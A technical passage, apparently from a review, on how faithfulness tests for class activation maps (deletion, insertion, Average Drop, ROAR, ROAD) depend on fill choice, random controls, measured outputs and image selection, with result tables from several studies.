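Wang and colleagues reported that Score-CAM outperformed earlier methods on both recognition and localisation. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) also ranked Score-CAM ahead of Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM in two sets of results. Average Drop was 26.1% for Score-CAM, 32.9% for Grad-CAM++ and 66.4% for Grad-CAM in one set, and 8.6%, 12.8% and 33.0% in the other. Score-CAM also had the highest Increase in Confidence of the three in both sets. Its lead is less impressive than it looks, because Average Drop closely resembles the measure Score-CAM uses to choose its weights.

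### Brain scans and photographs

In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 180 brain scans with EfficientNet-B1 and on 180 PASCAL VOC photographs with EfficientNet-B0. They left out Average Drop and Increase in Confidence because the Opti-CAM paper had identified a flaw in both. The table gives the mean areas under the curve for eight of their ten maps. SVD-Fusion CAM is their own method, described earlier.

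| Map | Scans, deletion ↓ | Scans, insertion ↑ | Photographs, deletion ↓ | Photographs, insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| LayerCAM | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.371 | 0.813 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.515 | 0.766 | 0.372 | 0.821 |
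| XGrad-CAM | 0.549 | 0.695 | 0.551 | 0.674 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.556 | 0.706 | 0.573 | 0.640 |

HiResCAM came first on three of the four measures. On the fourth, insertion on brain scans, it scored slightly below the two-layer SVD-Fusion map, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran significance tests only between their own method and the others, so it is unclear whether HiResCAM's lead over Grad-CAM is due to chance. They also had no random control, so the table shows that XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM did badly but not whether they did better than a random order.

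Merging two layers worsened their own map's deletion score on the brain scans, from 0.453 to 0.510. They suggest that deletion using a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing a solid block. They blame the test for the worse score, because altered scans look unlike any scan the network has seen, and they give more weight to insertion. This is a weak argument for discounting the deletion result, because insertion also uses altered scans and, according to *Making Sense of Dependence*, starts further from the real image than deletion does.

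Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on all four measures, which is the reverse of the original finding.

### Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM++ on sign language

A second study found the same reversal and included a random control. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and tested its maps on 200 images.

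| Map | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | Average Drop ↓ | Increase in Confidence ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% | 7.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – | – |

Both maps clearly beat the random order, so both contain information about what affects the output. The control also shows that the deletion areas are low partly because this network loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed. An area of 0.211 might have seemed a good result on one of the EfficientNets.

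Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the difference to the extent of the maps. Here the Grad-CAM++ maps were confined to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Masking with the narrower map removed context that the network needed. In the original study, Grad-CAM++ had the broader maps and the lower Average Drop, so the method with broader maps did better on that measure in both studies. Breadth is a less convincing explanation for the deletion results, because deletion tends to favour sharper maps. Grad-CAM's better deletion score suggests that it also ranked the pixels better.

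The activation function may have contributed to both reversals. The usual Grad-CAM++ formula assumes linear layers and ReLUs, and the original tests used ReLU networks. The sign-language network and the EfficientNets use Swish, which allows negative activations. If a channel's activations have a negative sum, the denominator 2 + S_k g can approach zero and give that channel a very large weight. Neither study tested this explanation. A test would require comparing the two methods on networks that differ only in their activation function.

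## Why ablation tests give conflicting results

Differences between networks may explain part of the reversal between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. But ablation tests can also give conflicting results for the same maps of the same network, because the result depends on the tester's choice of fill, measure, control, recorded output and images.

### The fill

A linear model is enough to show why the fill matters. Suppose the output is the sum of each input x_i times a weight w_i, plus a constant. If the tester replaces input i with a fill value r_i, the output falls by

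$$d_i = w_i \, (x_i - r_i)$$

Ranking the inputs by d_i gives the lowest deletion score, so the best ranking depends on r_i. In the small two-channel classifier, setting cells to zero gives falls of [4 3 / −1 0], which is the HiResCAM map. Replacing each cell with its channel's mean instead gives [1 2 / 0 0], so the most important cell changes from the top left to the top right.

A second map could rank the top right cell first and the top left cell second, and otherwise agree with HiResCAM. With zeros as the fill, HiResCAM has the better deletion area, 0.75 against 1. With channel means as the fill, and the same classifier and maps, the second map has the better area, 3.625 against 3.875.

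Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Back to the Baseline*. With a fill of zero, the best methods for a linear model are those that rank inputs by gradient times input. These include integrated gradients and RISE, a method from the paper that introduced deletion and insertion. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output for the masked image.

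When the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by the gradient alone is best, but their result has a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so adding it to an input with a positive weight raises the output. Starting with the most negative weights therefore gives the lowest deletion score, the reverse of what they state. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on the fill.

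They also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. Their eleven fills included noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The deletion ranking changed so much from one fill to another that a tester could pick a fill to favour a particular method. Deletion rankings were similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

Picard and colleagues argue that the nearly unchanged insertion ranking on the ResNet50 is not a reason to prefer insertion. For every altered image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the originals. This is probably because the network recognises the class during insertion while much of the image is still fill,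 so the score is already high at that stage. In their view, insertion mainly gives high scores to maps that quickly make the input resemble the training data, whatever the fill.

The measurement shows where on the curve the insertion score comes from, but it does not establish that this is why the ranking is stable. Ranking the methods using only the more natural images near the end of the curve would test this directly. Stability also depends on the network, since the insertion ranking varied more on the vision transformer.

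A good fill should remove information without producing strange images. The more a standard fill lowered the class scores, the further it moved the images from the training data. Most standard fills also did not work as a blank input, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the fill.

Software that paints in a plausible background does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. Whether the test removes the snow or the dog, the software fills the gap with snow, so the evidence the classifier relies on stays in the picture.

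Their own fill is an image that leaves the network's last layer with nothing to work on. They build it from waves, as in a Fourier transform. The strength r of each wave is fixed at its average over the dataset, and an optimiser adjusts only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\left( \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}) \right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves into an image, and f_ℓ gives the activations that enter the last layer. When those activations are zero, only the last layer's biases contribute to the class scores. This fill removed more information than the standard fills did for a given distance from the training data.

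That improves on both of their criteria, but it does not show that the resulting rankings are more accurate. The optimisation also applies to an image made entirely of fill, whereas a patch pasted into a photograph has edges and different surroundings, so it may well activate the last layers. Each network needs its own fill, which makes scores from different networks harder to compare.

Some kinds of image have a natural fill value. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied maps of silicon wafers in which each pixel marks a working chip, a defective chip or the background. Background pixels have the value zero, so filling a region with zero marks it as background. They tested a vision transformer with Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. They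 used Grad-CAM for three other networks, two of them convolutional.

When deleted pixels were set to zero, the vision transformer had the best deletion area, 0.221, compared with 0.486 for the ResNet. When they were blurred, the ResNet had the best, 0.559, compared with 0.693 for the vision transformer. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises a map that locates the cluster precisely. This is a good reason to prefer zeros on wafers, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where no pixel value means "nothing here".

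*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares four fills on breast MRI scans, using a transformer that classifies them as no lesion, benign or malignant. Three replace patches with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, stops the network from reading the removed patches, which is possible in transformers but not in ordinary convolutional networks. The table gives deletion areas for four of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention with gradients.

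| Map | Black | Minimum brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Poolpol and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two methods with every fill. Their order varies, but they differ by 0.01 or less, well within the margin of error. HiResCAM is always last of the four. The fill has a much larger effect on how the methods compare with random order. All four clearly beat random order with attention masking, but none does with black patches, which were darker than anything in the test scans.

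### Useless maps with good scores

A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so its Average Drop is zero, the best possible score, even though the map doesn't show which parts of the image matter. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* showed this with Fake-CAM, a map of ones with a single zero in one corner. The zero is needed because most software rescales maps to run from 0 to 1, which is impossible for a map with only one value.

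Fake-CAM also does well on Increase in Confidence. Hiding one corner pixel slightly raises the probability on some images and slightly lowers it on others, and the measure counts every rise equally, however small.

The same paper proposed a composite score, ADCC, that penalises such maps. It combines Average Drop with two other measures. *Complexity* is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity near 1. *Coherency* is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method computes from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean

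$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Average Drop}} \right)^{-1}$$

with Average Drop as a fraction. A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to 0.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested a different trivial map that avoids this, HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is about 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. Multiplying by it roughly halves the contrast of the picture, which many networks tolerate. If the probability does not fall at all, the ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

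HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. On the small classifier, HalfCAM would halve every cell and lower the score from 6 to 3. This 50% drop is better than the 67% for Grad-CAM and the 56% for Eigen-CAM.

Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop in the composite with ROAD, a test that depends only on the order of the pixels. HalfCAM scores poorly on ROAD because almost all its pixels are tied. The complexity term remains a problem, since it favours small maps even when a network has used most of the picture.

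Zhang and colleagues proposed another correction in the Opti-CAM paper. With Y_i for the class probability on the full image and O_i for the probability on the masked one, *Average Gain* is

$$\text{Average Gain} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

Average Gain replaces Increase in Confidence and measures how much masking raises the predicted probability, as a share of the most it could rise. Fake-CAM's increases are tiny, so it scores near zero on Average Gain even though it does well on Average Drop, and using the two measures together exposes it. But a high Average Gain requires the network to be more confident on the masked image than on the full one. There is no reason to expect this from a faithful map when the prediction already used all the available evidence.

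### Methods that optimise the test

Average Drop favors Score-CAM and Opti-CAM, because both choose their weights by how the network scores masked images. Opti-CAM searches for the best-scoring mask, so its Average Drop mostly measures how well the search worked. Average Gain has the same problem, because it measures the increase in score that the search is meant to produce.

Møller and colleagues deliberately train their method to score well on insertion. For each training image, the method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and compares the network's output with its output on the full image. Averaging this comparison over many values of k gives the area under the insertion curve, so training improves that area directly. They argue that if faithfulness means a good insertion curve, optimising the curve is the principled way to get a faithful map.

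The argument is sound if one accepts the premise. But if the curve only approximates faithfulness, a method that optimises it may also improve its score through the curve's flaws, such as its dependence on how the network reacts to a particular fill. Møller and colleagues also evaluate their maps on measures they did not train for, including a test that randomises the network's weights.

A method that works much like the deletion test can still do badly on it. RISE computes its maps from the network's responses to masked images, so it should do well on deletion. It did on the wafers, where its deletion areas were between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four networks, compared with 0.22 to 0.54 for Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM. But when Jia and colleagues repeated the test on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, RISE had areas between 0.66 and 0.94,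 and Grad-CAM did better on all three networks where it was used.

Finer masks did not generally help RISE on the photographs. Jia and colleagues suspect that pretraining had given the four networks different features. Another possibility is that a product looks defective when parts of it are blacked out. All the masks would then produce a high probability of "defective", and the differences between them would give RISE little information.

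Results on ImageNet are similarly uneven. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) compared 13 methods that work by hiding parts of the image. On VGG16, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.675, but its deletion score of 0.115 was worse than the 0.090 for a map of random values.

### Comparison with random order

As the sign-language study showed, removing any pixels can lower a network's confidence, so a fall means little unless it is compared with the fall from random removal. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) made this comparison for an EfficientNet-B0 trained to detect polyps in colonoscopy images. They replaced the image pixels with the top 20% of values in each map with ImageNet's mean colour and recorded the fall in the raw polyp score. As a control, they removed the same number of pixels at random, 20 times per image. The test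 images all showed polyps, and the network was at least 90% confident of a polyp in 172 of them.

| Pixels removed | Fall in score, 172 confident images | Fall in score, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.518 | −0.600 |
| Random | 1.906 | 0.562 |

Random removal lowered the score more than any of the five methods did in both groups. On the confident images, its margin of error overlaps with those of Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM, but its difference from the other three methods is large. Without this random control, all five methods would have appeared to pass on the confident images.

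The result does not prove that the maps are worthless, because it has several other possible explanations, including the choice of layer. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have produced the same maps from the features that enter a standard EfficientNet's final pooling, but their scores here are far apart. The maps therefore probably came from an earlier point in the network, where averaging gradients does more harm.

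The classifier was also trained mostly on polyps that doctors had lifted with a dyed fluid (702 of 721), while the test images showed ordinary polyps. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco found signs that the network relied on cues related to the dye. If so, it may respond to a solid grey block on pink tissue somewhat as it does to dye, which would explain why removing the highlighted region often raised the polyp score.

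The shape of the removed area may matter most. A class activation map is smooth, so its top 20% forms one or a few solid blobs. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco do not say what shape their random regions had. If the random pixels were scattered, removing them would have damaged textures and edges all over the picture, while removing a blob leaves most of it intact.

Danese and colleagues provide evidence for this effect, although they were not looking for it. Besides the random map, they tested a map that is brightest at the centre of the image. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, so the centre map did well on insertion, scoring 0.507 on VGG16 against 0.239 for the random map. On deletion, where lower scores are better, the random map did much better, with 0.090 against 0.169. Removing the middle of the picture, where the evidence usually is, did less damage than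 removing pixels in random order. The pattern was the same on ResNet-50.

On VGG16, the random map also had a better deletion score than 11 of the 13 methods, including LIME, but it had the worst insertion score of all. So if a map with smooth regions scores worse than random pixels on deletion, or better on insertion, that is only weak evidence about the map's quality. A fairer control would be a grid of random numbers, the same size as the activation map and enlarged in the same way, so that the random regions are as compact as the real ones.

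Scattering does not explain every poor result. On the wafers, Jia and colleagues compared each map with a random order of single pixels and used zeros as the fill in both tests.

| Network and map | Deletion ↓ | Random deletion | Insertion ↑ | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
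| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM scored close to random on both deletion and insertion, whereas it should have lost on deletion and won easily on insertion if scattered removal were the main problem. Its maps for the two convolutional networks also looked wrong, with a blob in much the same corner of the wafer whatever the defect.

The coarse grid is a likely cause. The wafer images were only 64 × 64 pixels, and Swin-Tiny reduces them to 2 × 2 cells in its final stage, as a standard ResNet or DenseNet would. A map with four cells can do little more than pick a quarter of the wafer. The ResNet's feature maps came from the layer that feeds the classifier, where Grad-CAM's weights are exact if the network uses global average pooling. The map would then be right about the cells but almost useless for ranking pixels. Jia and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM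 was no better than random here. That is fair for these maps, but a finer layer might have given a different result.

### Outputs, classes and images

Some studies record the raw class score and others the probability, and the two can favour different maps. Suppose a rival class always scores 0. Removing the top two regions of one map, one after the other, lowers the class score from 12 to 5 and then to 4, while doing the same with another map lowers it to 11 and then to −1. The raw score favours the first map, which has the lower average over the two steps (4.5 against 5). The probability favours the second, which averages 0.63 against 0.99, because the probability barely falls until the class score approaches the rival's.

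Which maps score best can also depend on how much of the deletion curve is measured. Removing the top 10% of pixels on the wafers lowered the probability by 0.142 for the DenseNet, 0.086 for Swin-Tiny and 0.046 for the ResNet. By this measure the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps were the best, though they had the worst area over the full curve. A map's brightest pixels can be well chosen even if the rest of its ranking is poor. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout over the full deletion curve and was slightly behind over the first 30%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

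Poolpol and colleagues list patch size among the choices that can affect a result, but did not vary it. Danese and colleagues point out that the relevant evidence in a very large image may occupy less than 0.01% of its area. A test that removes 1% at a time could delete all of that evidence in the first step, and would then be a poor measure of how precisely a map had located it. For such images, they start with much smaller steps.

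They also mention, but do not test, the choice between tracking the probability of the predicted class and that of the true class. This choice would matter in their study because the classifier was right on only 57% of the scans. When a network misclassifies an image, the probability of the true class is often low from the start, so the deletion area is low whatever the map shows and every method looks better.

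Attention Rollout gives the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM's map is specific to one class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than Attention Rollout's 0.413 and not far from the 0.512 for random order. They suggest that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from being given the class. But HiResCAM's area hardly changed under the same treatment, rising from 0.417 to 0.421. Grad-CAM's worse result may therefore be due partly to the absolute gradients, which stop positive and negative values from cancelling when Grad-CAM averages them.

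The choice of images can affect the result more than the choice of method. In the colonoscopy study, removing the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM lowered the score by 0.798 on the images where the network was confident, but raised it by 0.359 over the full set. The network was less than 80% confident of a polyp in 761 of the 1,000 images. For many of these, the test was measuring which pixels supported a class that the network had predicted with little confidence or had not predicted at all.

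The wafer results show an equally large effect within one method. For the DenseNet with Grad-CAM, the deletion area was 0.873 on wafers without a defect pattern and 0.151 on wafers almost covered in defects. Setting pixels to zero cannot add a defect, so deleting pixels from a clean wafer is unlikely to change the network's prediction. The gap between these two classes is more than twice the gap between the best and worst networks in the study. Changing the mix of images could therefore move an average more than changing the method.

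### Removing pixels in both orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed the *symmetric relevance gain* to make such tests more consistent. It is the area under the curve when the least relevant pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first. They found that with only one order of removal, the ranking of six methods depended on how the removed pixels were filled, and that combining both orders made the ranking more stable.

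Insertion minus deletion is zero on average for a random map, however quickly the network loses confidence, if both tests use the same fill. This is because reversing a random order gives another random order. In the wafer study, which used the same fill for both tests, random order scored −0.006 on the ResNet and 0 on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM scored 0.045 on the ResNet and −0.043 on the DenseNet, while Attention Rollout scored 0.468. Comparing these scores with zero shows which maps contained information about the ranking of pixels. Compact random regions also score zero on average, so the measure reduces the problem of scattered pixels too.

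Subtracting one curve from the other does not remove the dependence on the fill. In the small classifier, HiResCAM scores 4.5 with zeros, and the map that ranks the top right cell first scores 4. With channel means, HiResCAM scores 1.25 and the other map 1.75, so the fill still determines which map scores higher. This happens because, for any linear model, ranking by d_i is best in both directions, and d_i depends on the fill.

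Picard and colleagues tested the measure on 14,000 maps of a ResNet50, using 12 methods and 10 fills. The ranking of methods still varied with the fill, about as much as in the separate tests. They attribute the earlier, more favourable result to fills that removed relatively little information and left the images fairly natural. If they are right, combining the two orders gives consistent rankings across mild fills, but not when harsh ones are included.

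## Ablation tests that avoid unfamiliar images

When a network's confidence drops after parts of a photograph are removed, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the network's lack of training on images with holes. Some researchers try to separate the two causes by retraining the network on damaged images. Others make the holes less conspicuous or train the network to handle missing pixels before the test.

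### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image's pixels, such as 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
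4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other shares.

If the ranking is good, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour removes the evidence, so accuracy should fall steeply. The new network was trained on images containing mean-coloured pixels, so these are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look reasonable, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

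On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the drop without retraining came mainly from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

Heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random removal, and usually did worse. The results were similar on photographs of birds and food. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute a heatmap for each of several noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original values.

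None of the 18 methods was an activation map. The study also required a great deal of computation, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets, so later tests that included Grad-CAM mostly used small images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 × 32 pixel images. Grad-CAM was one of three that clearly did best, and the other two were versions of the paper's own method.

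*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that Grad-CAM did well on CIFAR-10. Removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients did not change accuracy after retraining, while removing them in Grad-CAM's order lowered it. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The paper suggested that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and blurring the maps from its own method closed the gap.

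### The advantage of smooth maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) studied this effect in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* using CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They randomly removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle from the images. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
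| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing the rectangle does far more damage than removing scattered pixels, although neither method uses any information about the network. A retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird. In ordinary deletion, scattered removal can do more damage, so retraining may reverse the bias. Random pixels are therefore too weak a control for activation maps in ROAR, because a smooth map could beat them through its shape alone.

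Song and colleagues then processed finished heatmaps with either a blur or a filter that spreads the brightest values. In 150 of 162 comparisons, accuracy after retraining fell, which counts as an improvement. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth. Across the unprocessed methods, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

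They correctly argue that a blur cannot add information about the network, since it uses only the map, so a better score does not prove that the map is more informative. But some of the improvement from blurring may be genuine, just as averaging ten noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature without adding information. The rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because they contain no information about the network.

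### Testing a different network

ROAR computes the maps from one network and measures the accuracy of other networks. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the *dataset's* key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

A proof by Song and colleagues shows that ROAR can favour an unfaithful method. In simplified form, each image has two pixels that are black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Suppose one network uses the first pixel and another, badly trained, uses the second. A faithful method highlights whichever pixel the network uses. A method that always highlights the first pixel produces the same maps for every network, yet it gets the better ROAR score because removing that pixel always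 removes the information needed to predict the label.

Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. The toy train network introduced earlier relies mainly on rails, so a faithful map highlights them. If the tester removes the rails from every photograph, a new network trained on the altered photographs can learn to recognise the carriages instead. Accuracy then barely falls, which makes the faithful map look poor. Hooker and colleagues remove several different shares of the pixels so that accuracy will drop suddenly once the last copy of the evidence is gone. This can show that the evidence was redundant, but not which copy the original network used.

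### Holes that reveal the class

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the tester removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can then classify each image by which side the hole is on, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

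They express the leak in terms of *mutual information*, I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. With x′ for the altered image, C for the class and M for the mask (the shape of the removed area),

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image.

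If left and right are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. Suppose the tester removes the whole object and fills the hole with grey. The remaining pixels carry no information about the class, and the mask carries one bit. The mask adds nothing to what the filled image already shows, because the hole is plainly visible. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If nobody could detect the fill, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

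*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained network extra cues. Rong and colleagues later measured how strong these cues are by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

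Those masks came from variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which can trace an object's outline pixel by pixel. Activation maps are coarser, so their masks probably reveal less, but the experiment did not test them.

### ROAD

Remove and Debias (ROAD), also by Rong and colleagues, makes the holes harder to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours counting twice as much as the four diagonal ones:

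$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel is set to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When several adjacent pixels are missing, each depends on the others, so the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to recognise exact averages.

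Rong and colleagues tested how well this *noisy linear imputation* hides which pixels were replaced by training a small network to pick them out. The network made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour and many more with the new fill.

A less conspicuous fill also makes the images less strange, so ROAD skips the retraining and tests the original network. Rong and colleagues plot its accuracy separately for removing the most and the least relevant pixels first. Domeniconi and colleagues combine the two orders into a single score for each image:

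$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left( p(x_k^{\text{least}}) - p(x_k^{\text{most}}) \right)$$

Here p is the class probability, and x_k is the image with a share k of its pixels removed in the order indicated. k takes the values 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with the least relevant pixels removed, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the most relevant removed, the score is 0.8 − 0.275 = 0.525. A random order scores zero on average, as with the symmetric relevance gain.

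Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under different conditions and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
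| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining changed the rankings little, which is the main justification for skipping it. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The gain in consistency did not fully carry over to Food-101, which has larger images. The new fill made the two removal orders agree more when the model was retrained but slightly less when it was not, and ROAD does not retrain the model. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy, because both orders can share the same bias. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, smoother maps again did better, in 154 of 162 comparisons.

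Activation maps are a difficult case for this fill. The network used to detect filled pixels was tested on randomly chosen ones, most of which have intact neighbours unless a large share of the image is removed. Ablation based on an activation map usually removes a solid region, and averaging inward from its edges leaves a smooth patch that is probably easier to detect.

In vision transformers, attention masking can exclude parts of an image without filling them in. Poolpol and colleagues used this method on breast MRI scans. In their insertion test, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, HiResCAM 0.583 and random order 0.505.

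### Training with missing patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, instead prepare the network for the test. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training an existing network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), blanking out one random patch in half of the images. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn and record how much the class score falls. Finally, they sum the map's values in each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in class score, averaged over the ImageNet validation set.

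The test images match the training images, since both have at most one blank patch. The patch is placed at random during training, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from its position. The same network produces the maps and test results for every method. However, the findings apply to the retrained network and may not hold for the original. The retrained ResNet-50 seems close to the original, with an accuracy of 76.9% compared with 76.1%, but retraining raised its accuracy after removal of the most damaging patch from 41.9% to 54.0%.

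The table shows the correlations for ResNet-50 before and after the extra training. Integrated gradients here works on pixels and needs a starting image, which was either noise or all zeros.

| Method | Original network | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, from noise | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 | 0.213 |
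| Integrated gradients, from zeros | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| LayerCAM | 0.302 | 0.192 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.220 | 0.102 |

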